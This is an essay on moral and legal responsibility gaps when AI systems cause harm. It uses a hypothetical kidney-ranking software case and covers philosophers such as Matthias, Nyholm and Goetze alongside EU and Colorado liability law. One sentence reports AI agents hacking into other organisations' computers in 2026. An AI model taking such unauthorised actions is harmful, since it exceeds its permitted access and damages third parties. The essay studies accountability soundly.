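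Those results are less reassuring than they look because they come from cases similar to the training data, and the dangerous cases may be dissimilar. Even if a company knows that its software agrees with people nine times out of ten, it does not know in which cases the software will disagree.

Whether there is a responsibility gap in the kidney case depends partly on what the residents would have said about the two real patients. If most of them would have chosen the 30-year-old, the software did what it was supposed to do, and its decision was foreseeable. The family can still object that nobody should have let the residents' preferences decide, but the company and the hospital made that choice knowingly, so there is no gap.

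Now suppose most residents would have chosen the 60-year-old, and the software favoured the 30-year-old only because an engineer entered years of benefit in decades. Nobody wanted or predicted this result, so it is a better candidate for a gap. But testing one pair like the real one would have revealed the problem, and the company was careless if it didn't run such a test. A gap is more likely with a system like Delphi, which accepts almost any description of a situation. Its designers can test only a tiny fraction of what people might ask, and could miss a serious fault even if they take great care.

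### Whether the gap is new

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies can also do harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. If so, learning machines only add to an old problem.

Defenders of the gap can reply that a culprit who is hard to find is different from no culprit. Lauwaert and Oimann, who are not defenders, illustrate the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Matthias, by contrast, describes cases in which even the most thorough inquiry would find nobody responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci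 accept that such cases can occur, and think that opaque software makes them more likely by giving everyone involved a better excuse.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that there is no responsibility gap for self-driving cars as long as people can control and update them. He sees the car as working with people who set its goals, so we should ask which of them are most responsible. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) lists the questions Nyholm would ask: who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands how it works.

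De Jong objects that the answers may point to different people who are not working together. In the kidney case, for example, the coordinator supervises the software, the hospital can switch it off and is best placed to monitor its results, the residents supplied the preferences, and the company understands how it works. De Jong adds that even if we identify everyone, their combined blame may be less than the harm seems to warrant. This assumes that a death warrants a fixed amount of blame. If each party was only slightly careless, each may deserve only slight blame, however terrible the result.

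### Several gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think there are four responsibility gaps rather than one, and all four could arise at the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in the kidney case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | The company tested the software carefully but missed the error |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The coordinator cannot tell the family why the 30-year-old came first |
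| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The hospital is public, but the company keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The engineers leave fairness to the hospital, whose managers assume the engineers have dealt with it |

The two accountability gaps are failures of answerability. Active responsibility concerns the duties people have before anything goes wrong. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that we can learn from talk of gaps in medicine about obligations that health professionals have whether or not they use AI.

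A measure that closes one gap may leave the others open. Insurance would pay the family but explain nothing to them. Publishing the software might explain the ranking but still leave no one to blame. Better training for the engineers might prevent future deaths but would not address this one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend "meaningful human control" instead of a separate fix for each gap. Designers would plan the whole arrangement of people, rules and software so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept defective and dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

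A defender of this view can accept all these distinctions. Matthias's argument is mainly about blame, and a hospital that explained everything perfectly might still have nobody to blame. The gaps can also make one another worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to take care.

### Living with a gap

Some critics accept that there will be responsibility gaps but do not think we need to close them all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the view of the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

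Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that this argument nearly assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for a learning system, whose behaviour may depend on its manufacturer, programmers and users. The kidney software is a small example, since nobody has settled how many unusual pairs of patients a careful company should test.

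Lauwaert and Oimann think there is no responsibility gap in most cases, but they argue that a gap would not necessarily be a disaster. Blame helps to prevent further harm, but a programmer may do that by correcting the software. Blame also affirms that the victim mattered, but a funeral can do this too. A critic could answer that the family may want to hear from the hospital as well as hold a funeral, and that a programmer can correct only the faults that somebody has found.

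A gap might even be welcome. Danaher points out that if people keep encountering harms for which nobody deserves to suffer, opponents of retribution may find it easier to win support for a system that aims to reduce harm. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against the retributive intuitions behind the gap. But people may still act on those intuitions even if they are mistaken, so the danger of scapegoating remains. Giving up retribution also would not meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who was responsible and why.

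Others would fill the gap by having somebody volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a military robot in advance. Nyholm and Lang argue that opaque healthcare AI creates serious gaps, and that the people involved should take some responsibility even for what is not strictly their fault. This would give the kidney patient's family somebody to turn to. Proposing it also means accepting Matthias's main point, because nobody would need to volunteer if somebody were already fully to blame.

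### How specific foresight must be

Critics and defenders of this view disagree mainly about how specifically people must be able to foresee what a machine will do to be responsible for it. Matthias requires foresight of the machine's particular act and rejects general statistics as a substitute. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but someone who knows that errors will happen has foreseen something. Lauwaert and Oimann think it is enough to foresee the kind of accident, though they accept that there may be a responsibility gap when even the kind is unforeseeable. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) grants that people sometimes lack control and knowledge, but still traces responsibility to those who delegated the decision.

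The second premise of Matthias's argument therefore looks true if the company had to foresee this exact ranking, and false if it only had to foresee that its software would sometimes rank patients badly. Neither standard works well. The first would also excuse a drunk driver who does not know whom the car will hit. The second would leave hardly any responsibility gaps, because every designer knows that machines make mistakes.

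Under a standard between the two, the company would be responsible if it should have foreseen that an older patient with more to gain might lose out to a younger one with less. It probably should have, since a single test would have shown this. The same standard could still leave nobody to blame for harm done by a much larger system if its designers could not have known what kind of mistake to look for.

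## The view that designers and deployers answer for the machine

Even if nobody foresaw that the software would put the 30-year-old first, the company and the hospital might still be responsible for the result, because neither had to build or buy a machine that chooses between patients. Some arguments for this view support blame, while others support only a duty to pay or to put things right.

### What the company and the hospital did

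The company chose which patients to show the residents, which residents to ask and how to combine their answers. It also chose not to ask for reasons, presumably because clicks are easier to collect than explanations. That choice weakens the excuse that it did not know the residents' reasons.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, contrasts two views of when people are to blame for what they did in ignorance. Michael Zimmerman thinks they are to blame only if their ignorance came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks they can be to blame without realising that they were doing wrong, if the ignorance came from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. An engineer who thought it wrong to leave out the reasons, but did so to save money, could be to blame on either view, while one who never considered the matter could be to blame only on Sher's.

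The hospital chose to let software rank its patients when it could have used a committee of doctors or a written rule. It cannot excuse itself just by saying the software was unpredictable. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that if you knowingly use a dangerous device that works at random, you can be responsible for the harm it does even though you could not have predicted it.

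The company also earns a fee and the hospital saves staff time, so it seems fair that they should bear some of the losses. But benefit alone does not make anyone responsible. The 30-year-old patient gained the most, and nobody would hold that patient responsible for the death. Benefit therefore matters only for those who also had some control, and it is a better reason to make them pay compensation than to blame them.

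Finally, the company can test the software on any pair of patients, and the hospital can watch which patients it puts first. Goetze cites Donald Gotterbarn and John Ladd, who argue that computing professionals should take responsibility because they are in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. Goetze thinks they are on the right track, but he objects that being well placed to help doesn't make someone responsible for what has already happened. A passing doctor may be the best person to treat a car crash victim without being responsible for the crash. Unlike the doctor, the company created the danger it is well placed to remove.

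### Nyholm's argument from supervision

Nyholm starts with two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla said that its customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology.

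Nyholm thinks that people remain responsible in both kinds of case, although not always the same people. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine's unpredictability could relieve people of responsibility only if the machine acted independently of them.
2. Self-driving cars and military robots do not choose their own main goals. People set the goals, supervise the machines, and can stop or update them.
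3. A machine that pursues other people's goals under their supervision is collaborating with them, even if it does most of the work.
4. When a responsible person directs a partner who cannot be responsible, that person answers for what they do together.
5. So the people who direct these machines are responsible for what the machines do.

Nyholm supports the third and fourth steps by comparing machines to small children. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, but if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and makes sure the job is done properly, they are acting together. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun and does most of the work, we would hold the adult responsible.

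The second step does not fit every machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked into other organisations' computers in 2026. Nyholm accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost control of an advanced robot, or if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere. But people do control the kidney software. The hospital chooses what it ranks, the coordinator can reject its answer, and the company can change its weights. If adding up points is not really acting, then the software cannot collaborate with anyone, but that would support Nyholm's view, because the people would be the only ones who had acted.

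A more serious problem is that the bank robber wanted the robbery to happen, whereas the hospital may not have wanted to pass over the patient with more to gain. If the child raking leaves suddenly throws the rake and injures a neighbour, whether the parent is to blame seems to depend on whether the parent could have expected this or had time to stop it. Nyholm deliberately begins with machines that work as intended, so the argument is strongest if the residents and the hospital wanted to favour the young, and weaker if the ranking was a mistake.

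Responsibility also depends on how much supervision there really is. If the coordinator sees only a list of names, Nyholm thinks we should ask who else monitors the software and who can update it, and we may end up holding mainly the company responsible.

### Goetze's argument from moral entanglement

Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame, but argues that the makers of a machine should still do much of what we would expect from someone who was to blame. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

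Goetze also discusses Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver has a relation to the death that a bystander does not have, and we expect him to feel it.

Goetze thinks it is unclear in these cases where a person's agency ends. The parents have shaped how their child behaves, and the driver may wonder what he could have done differently. Goetze calls this *moral entanglement*. Developers are entangled even with a program that works out its own rule from data, because they choose the data, decide what counts as success in training and judge when the training is finished. Deployers are entangled too, because they decide what situations the program will face.

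When such a program does harm, Goetze thinks these people should take responsibility by apologising, offering compensation where they can, explaining what happened and changing the system. For the kidney patient's family, this would mean hearing from both the company and the hospital.

A company that used only people's verdicts, without their reasons, would struggle to explain the decision. It could tell the family how much youth had counted, but not why. If Goetze is right that the company owes the family an explanation, then by leaving out the reasons, the company made itself unable to give an explanation it could expect to owe.

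Goetze makes the strength of an entanglement depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity. Parents usually have stronger duties than citizens, for example, because parenthood usually matters more to people than nationality. But engineers who see their work as just a job would then owe the family less than engineers who are proud of their profession, which seems backwards. Goetze could reply that engineers also have professional duties, whatever they feel about their work, but acknowledges that those duties are hard to enforce. A computing association can expel a member who breaks its code of conduct, but unlike a doctor found guilty of malpractice, the member can carry on working.

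### "We only taught it what people think"

The company might answer that the residents chose the younger patients and that it only recorded their choices. This defence has some merit, because a software company has no special authority to decide who should get a kidney, and people would have more reason to complain if its engineers had made up the weights.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term *moral outsourcing* for placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something outside oneself, often an algorithm. For example, people get angry with machines for taking jobs when they could be angry with the companies that decided to use them. In the kidney case, this may happen twice, with the hospital placing responsibility on the software and the company placing it on the residents.

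It can be right to ask other people for moral guidance, as when a hospital consults local residents about its priorities. But a company should not use a consultation to disown decisions that the people it consulted did not make. How well consultation works as a defence depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Does the defence excuse the company? |
|---|---|
| Most residents really would choose the younger patient, even with less to gain | It answers the charge that the company invented the preference, but does not show that the preference should decide who gets a kidney |
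| The younger patient gained more years in every pair that the residents saw | No, because the company never asked them about a case like the real one |
| The 30-year-old came first because an engineer entered benefit in decades | No, because the residents' answers fitted the opposite ranking equally well |
| Averaging produced a rule that no resident held | No, because the company chose to average |
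| Hardly anyone over 60 took part | No, although the hospital shares the fault if it asked for that group |
| Some residents clicked without reading | Partly, because the company could not prevent this entirely but could have repeated some questions to check |

In most of these cases, the company taught the software one interpretation of people's answers rather than what people think, and the residents might have rejected that interpretation.

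Even when the software correctly predicts the residents' judgements, the hospital can hardly use them as a defence, because it decided to let them govern real transplants. We would also reject the defence if the residents were prejudiced. A hospital that put homeless patients last could not excuse itself by showing that most local people would do the same.

The company would have a better excuse if a legislature had openly debated the priorities, passed them into law and hired the company to carry them out. Unlike the residents who clicked on pairs of patients, citizens would then have known that somebody was making a binding decision, and could have argued about it and voted against the people who made it.

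### Strict liability and the new European directive

The legal form of this view is strict liability, which does not depend on fault. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) takes an economic justification for it from American product law. If manufacturers bear the financial risk of defects, the price of a product will reflect its full cost, and people may then make better decisions about what to produce and buy. Hooker would stop asking whether the machine or its designer is "responsible" and look for incentives that lead to good results.

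The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends strict liability to software. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive will apply to products that first go on sale or into use from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive will still cover earlier ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start date one day earlier.

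If a defective product kills or injures someone, the manufacturer must pay compensation. "Manufacturer" includes organisations that develop a product for their own use, so a hospital that wrote its own software could be liable. A hospital that bought software and then substantially modified it, perhaps by retraining it on different residents' judgements, might also be liable.

A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can continue to learn. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the directive's preamble states that manufacturers remain liable if they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer could therefore not escape liability merely by arguing, as Matthias does, that such machines are beyond their makers'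 control.

It is harder to decide whether the kidney software is defective. One of the two patients had to miss out, so that outcome alone doesn't show a defect. The older patient's family would have quite a strong case if the patient lost the kidney because of an engineer's choice of units, and a weaker one if the software had accurately reproduced a preference for younger patients that the hospital knew about and wanted. A judge would then have to decide what kind of ranking a patient is entitled to expect, which is close to the moral question that the company left to the residents.

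The family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, but the directive makes this easier. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as the pairs of patients it showed to residents. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the company fails to disclose what the court orders, the court will presume that the software was defective. If the software is so complex that the defect is still too difficult to prove after disclosure, the court must presume a defect if the family can show that one is likely. The same applies to the link between the defect and the death. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

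Holding designers and deployers responsible could make it risky for a company to sell a system that nobody can explain. If the company cannot say why its software ranked one patient above another, it may have trouble persuading a court that the ranking was not a mistake.

The company has one defence that involves foresight. Izquierdo Grau's *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* discusses the rule that producers are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is much narrower than not having known about the defect. A single test would have revealed the kidney software's problem, so the defence would probably fail even if nobody at the company thought to run one. Member states can also remove the defence for particular types of product.

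A hospital that only bought the software is usually not liable under this directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. The Commission warned in the preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces, that victims, companies and insurers could not be sure how courts would apply existing law to AI, and that countries might adopt conflicting rules. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The family would therefore have to rely on national law to win a claim against the hospital for careless use of the software.

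### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado has taken a different approach with a law that its governor signed in May 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those about health care, so it would probably cover the kidney software unless an exemption applied.

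According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official summary of the bill, the law settles how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers when somebody sues for discrimination under existing law, with each answering for its relative share. Patients would not get a new right to sue. People who suffer a bad outcome can also ask for a human to review the decision. A review would have been valuable to the 60-year-old before the transplant, but it cannot recover the kidney once surgeons have given it to someone else.

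The rule for dividing fault would help the family only if the ranking was unlawful discrimination. The hospital would no doubt argue that a patient's age is medically relevant. If the real problem was an engineer's mistake over units, the ranking may not have been discrimination, in which case the rule would not apply.

In Colorado, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. Suppose the company sold its software only for breaking ties, as Freedman and colleagues used theirs, but the hospital used it to rank every patient. Under the Colorado law, the hospital would probably be liable instead of the company. In the European Union, the company might still have to pay if it could reasonably have expected hospitals to use the software this way.

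### When each can point to the other

Both sets of rules make it harder for a company and a hospital to shift responsibility onto each other. Under the European directive, the manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, or pay less because someone else was also careless. If the coordinator accepted the ranking without reading it, the company would still owe the family full compensation. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that in Colorado, a developer or deployer cannot enforce a contract that makes someone else pay for its own discrimination.

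Laws differ on who bears the loss when one party cannot pay. Suppose a court awards the family $100,000 and finds the company 70% at fault and the hospital 30%, but the company is bankrupt. If each party owes only its share, the family gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the family could collect the whole $100,000 from the hospital, which could then try to recover $70,000 from the company. Colorado's new law does not create joint and several liability where it did not already exist. The European directive allows it, but only between parties liable under the directive, such as the manufacturers of a product and of a defective component, and not a hospital that only bought the software.

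Dividing the money does not settle who is to blame. De Jong's worry about people who are not really working together applies to the hospital and the company, but here we can often point to separate mistakes. The company should have tested the software on unusual pairs, and the hospital should have asked whether anybody had. Neither mistake excuses the other. The worry is more serious when each did its own part carefully and the harm came from the combination.

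### Whether liability would deter useful systems

If companies have to pay for harms they could not have prevented, they might stop making systems that do more good than harm. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, two philosophers Nyholm discusses, worry about this with self-driving cars. They propose that all users of the cars share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. In hospitals, a similar scheme would keep the software on sale and compensate the family, but it would also give the company less reason to test its product.

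The European directive makes the company liable only if its product is defective, so the company would not have to compensate every patient who died without a kidney. The worry would be justified if it did, because every ranking places some patients below others and nobody could afford to sell ranking software on those terms.

The company could still face an imbalance. If its software led to ten more successful transplants than the old system but a defect killed one patient, the company would have to pay for the death and receive only its ordinary fee for the successes. Goetze similarly objects that strict liability has no equivalent of praise. The company could raise its price to cover the expected claims, as Hooker suggests, but a hospital with a tight budget might then keep using a worse system.

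On the other hand, liability can encourage care without a detailed list of precautions. Colorado's new law drops an earlier requirement to assess the impact of automated systems, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that companies may make such assessments anyway because of the new liability rules. Neither the Colorado law nor the new European rules apply yet, so no one has yet seen whether they will make companies more careful or drive them away.

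### Compensation without blame or an apology

Goetze's main objection to strict liability is that it solves the wrong problem. A court can order the company to compensate the family without finding that it did anything wrong, so the family can't tell from the order whether to blame the company. The company might pay without explaining the ranking or apologising, and its lawyers might well advise against an apology.

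This is a good reason not to treat strict liability as a complete answer, but it doesn't justify rejecting it. The family may need money whether or not anyone was at fault, and a long argument about blame could delay it. The company's engineers and the hospital could still apologise and explain, as Goetze thinks they should.

But Goetze's solution has a similar limitation. The parents in the gravy example and the truck driver are not at fault, so they can apologize without admitting to anything. If the company sold the software without testing it properly, the family could reasonably want it to admit that it had been careless. Paying them and expressing the same kind of regret as an unlucky driver would not be enough.

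## The view that an operator who is given reasons should answer

The kidney patient's family may want to find the person who made the decision, knew what it meant and deserves blame if it was wrong. The coordinator is the obvious candidate, but if they see only a ranking, they know very little about what accepting it means. In 2022, Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued that the way to make such a person responsible is to give them the machine's reasons along with its recommendation.

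### The argument from responsibility to reasons

Baum and colleagues discuss Herbert, a manager who uses software to choose between job applicants. The software marks down April, a well-qualified applicant, because she is a Black woman. Herbert has good grounds to trust the software, which an independent body has approved, so he rejects her. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. When a machine contributes to a serious wrong, there should be someone it is fair to blame.
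2. If the machine decides by itself, there may be no such person.
3. The best candidate is therefore a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who receives the machine's recommendation and makes the final decision.
4. That person is to blame only if they could have known what they were doing, including whatever made it wrong.
5. Someone who sees only a recommendation often could not have known this.
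6. So the machine should supply its reasons.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for the first step. People who expect blame for bad decisions take more care over them. April also seems entitled to more than an explanation, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people set up the system that harmed her. They think she should be able to resent somebody and demand amends from that person. This is a reason to organise the work so that somebody makes the decision knowing what it involves, though it doesn't make anyone guilty after the fact.

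The second step depends on cases in which the makers did nothing wrong. Careful testing can miss an unusual combination of facts, and even the best possible hiring software might treat a few applicants unfairly. The kidney company is at fault if it skipped a simple test, and Baum and colleagues allow makers to share the blame. They also make exceptions for decisions that leave a person no time to check, as in a self-driving car, and for decisions with very little at stake.

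The fourth step applies the knowledge condition to different descriptions of the same act. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible for the rejection and not for the discrimination. The coordinator may likewise be responsible for accepting the ranking but not for putting youth ahead of benefit.

The problem is worse if the operator disagrees with the machine. Suppose Herbert had put April in his top three because of her grades, her experience and her foreign language, but the software left her out. It might be biased, or it might have detected that applicants like her soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that it would be arbitrary either to follow the software or to overrule it. They think its advice is pointless when Herbert agrees with it, because he would have made the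 same choice without it.

This goes too far, since a good track record can be a reason to defer. Suppose Herbert picks the better of two applicants 80% of the time, the software does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the software is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only Herbert is right in 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so when they disagree, the software is right about 69% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. But Herbert still wouldn't know whether he was discriminating.

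An employer can judge hiring software by how well the recruits did. The coordinator cannot judge the kidney software in the same way, because its record would show only how often it matched the residents' choices. The case for giving reasons is therefore stronger for a machine trained on people's verdicts than for the hiring software that Baum and colleagues had in mind.

### What the coordinator would need to see

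Baum and colleagues want a *reason explanation*, which lists the main facts that produced the recommendation and shows whether each counted for or against it, and how strongly. An operator who disagrees with the recommendation can then work out where the disagreement lies. The software may have the wrong figure for the years a patient would gain, or it may have the right figure but give it very little weight.

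In one version of the kidney software, an engineer entered years of benefit in decades. An accurate explanation would show that the 30-year-old received about 1.44 points for being three decades younger and lost about 0.05 for gaining five fewer years. A coordinator who read this would have good reason to stop, because five years of life should surely count for more than that. If the coordinator accepted the ranking anyway, ignorance would be a poor excuse.

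Other true explanations would be less useful. If a coordinator were told only that the older patient would have come first had the two been the same age, they would not learn how little the extra years counted.

Baum and colleagues also want explanations to show when one fact cancels another. In one of their examples, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, so her time there no longer counts in her favour. Similarly, residents who favoured younger patients only because they expected them to benefit more may not have counted youth in a patient's favour when they didn't expect that benefit. The kidney software gives the 30-year-old the same 1.44 points regardless, and even a perfectly accurate explanation would not show that these residents might have wanted to remove them.

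The coordinator could settle the matter by deciding whether youth should count, and could then answer for that judgement. But the hospital presumably bought the software so that priorities would come from the residents and not from whoever was on duty. Because nobody recorded the residents' reasons, the coordinator may have to choose between following the residents' judgement blindly and replacing it.

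### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, put less weight on the operator. In the debate on autonomous weapons, where the idea began, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that control was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed one from the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza on how people can be responsible for actions that have causes outside them.

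They set two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what the system can do and why its use matters morally.

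Being in the loop isn't enough to make a person responsible. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may have neither the information nor the options to influence what matters. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may not understand what the machine can do.

The kidney software with the error in its units fails the tracking condition badly. The 60-year-old would rank equally with the 30-year-old only if the transplant gave the older patient about 150 more years of life than it gave the younger one. If the hospital wanted kidneys to go where they would do the most good, its software hardly responded to that reason. Showing the coordinator every weight would not change this, but it would give them a chance to reject the result.

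Conversely, the hospital might satisfy both conditions without showing the coordinator anything. Suppose one of its transplant doctors had tried the software on many unusual pairs, understood how it weighed age against benefit, and confirmed that it ranked patients as the hospital intended. The software's decisions would then trace back to the doctor, and the coordinator might only handle the paperwork. Some writers on weapons would not accept this arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention Asaro, who insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but also Roorda, who thinks proper planning under NATO's procedures can be enough.

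Both conditions are harder to meet with bare verdicts. If the hospital aimed to respect the residents' reasons, nobody can check whether the software tracks those reasons, because nobody knows what they were. Tracing can also fail when knowledge is divided, for example if only the engineer understands the weights and only the coordinator understands transplant medicine.

### Acting on a moral verdict taken on trust

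Suppose the software is right about the two patients and the coordinator accepts its ranking without knowing the reasons for it. It is not obvious what is wrong with that. Philosophers discuss a similar question about *moral testimony*, which means taking someone's word that something is right or wrong. Most of us take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so.

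The philosopher Alison Hills thinks the friend can pass on knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why, and can judge a similar case in which some facts are different. Paulina Sliwa, who defends moral testimony, replies that it is often sensible to ask for moral advice, for example when we know our own interests are likely to distort our judgement.

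The coordinator would lack what Hills describes. They could not tell the family why the kidney went to the 30-year-old, and would not notice when the usual reasons did not apply to a patient. But people in hospitals often follow rules they don't fully understand, and we rarely think less of them for it. A coordinator who applied a committee's written policy could refer the family to the committee, just as somebody who took a friend's advice about meat could ask the friend for reasons.

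A coordinator who uses the kidney software may have nobody to question about its ranking. No person ever judged that this particular 30-year-old should come before this particular 60-year-old, so the coordinator is not really relying on anyone's testimony.

This suggests that the coordinator's lack of understanding matters less than everybody else's. If so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right to ask for at least one person who understands the system, wherever that person works. A doctor the coordinator could phone might help as much as a list of reasons on a screen. The coordinator might still be to blame for trusting the software too easily, depending on what evidence they had that it was trustworthy.

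### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures over which they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically after a fault in its cooling system, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

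Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and chosen to keep the reactor running. Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009 after the pilots of a highly automated aircraft made a mistake. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, then faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter.

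Baum and colleagues could reply that Three Mile Island supports their view. The operators lacked the information they needed, so it was unfair to put most of the blame on them, and better instruments might have prevented the accident. On this view, giving operators reasons makes them responsible decision-makers rather than crumple zones.

This reply works only if the operator also has control. An explanation gives the coordinator knowledge, but not the time to read it, the authority to overrule the software or protection from a manager who dislikes delays. If the hospital allows two minutes for each patient and displays 20 weights, the coordinator may be no better able to judge the ranking than before, but they will look more guilty because the company can show that the reasons were on the screen. Adding explanations without control could make the crumple zone worse. It could also weaken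 the incentive for care that Baum and colleagues start from, because a company that expects the coordinator to take the blame has less reason to test its software.

A hospital can divide responsibility among several people. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss a proposed "digital tumor board", software that scores breast cancer treatments by their probability given doctors' past decisions, and lists similar earlier cases. They think responsibility for a bad recommendation could fall on the software's developers, the company that supplies it, the hospital, the doctor and even the people whose data it uses. They describe this spread as normal in medicine. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can still sue the treating doctor for malpractice. Bleher and Braun think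 a responsibility gap appears when people manage this spread badly. Managing it well for the kidney software would mean agreeing before the first transplant who tests the software, who may overrule it and who talks to the families.

### Whether an explanation makes the machine look responsible

Explanations might also move blame away from people altogether. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons on which they acted. If software appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may treat it as acting on reasons and capable of deserving blame. They may also see it as more capable or deliberate than software that gives no reasons. This would make the designers' role harder to see.

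They worry that post-hoc explanations, which a system produces after its decision, may not describe how it reached that decision. They prefer systems that people can understand directly, because the designers' choices remain visible.

Lima and colleagues think that explanations may even shift responsibility onto the people a system harms. Telling applicants what would have changed the result can make them seem to have had some control over it. This is misleading if they cannot act on the information, as when a 60-year-old learns that being 30 would have secured the kidney. Designers also choose what an explanation includes, so they could use it to draw attention away from themselves.

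Much of this argument is a prediction about how people will react. It implies that explanations will lead people to blame the machine more, whereas supporters of explainable AI expect explanations to help trace responsibility back to people.

### Experiments on whether explanations move blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested the effect of explanations in three online studies with 209, 406 and 538 participants. Each participant read a short story about a person called Taylor and rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user (the organisation that used it) deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

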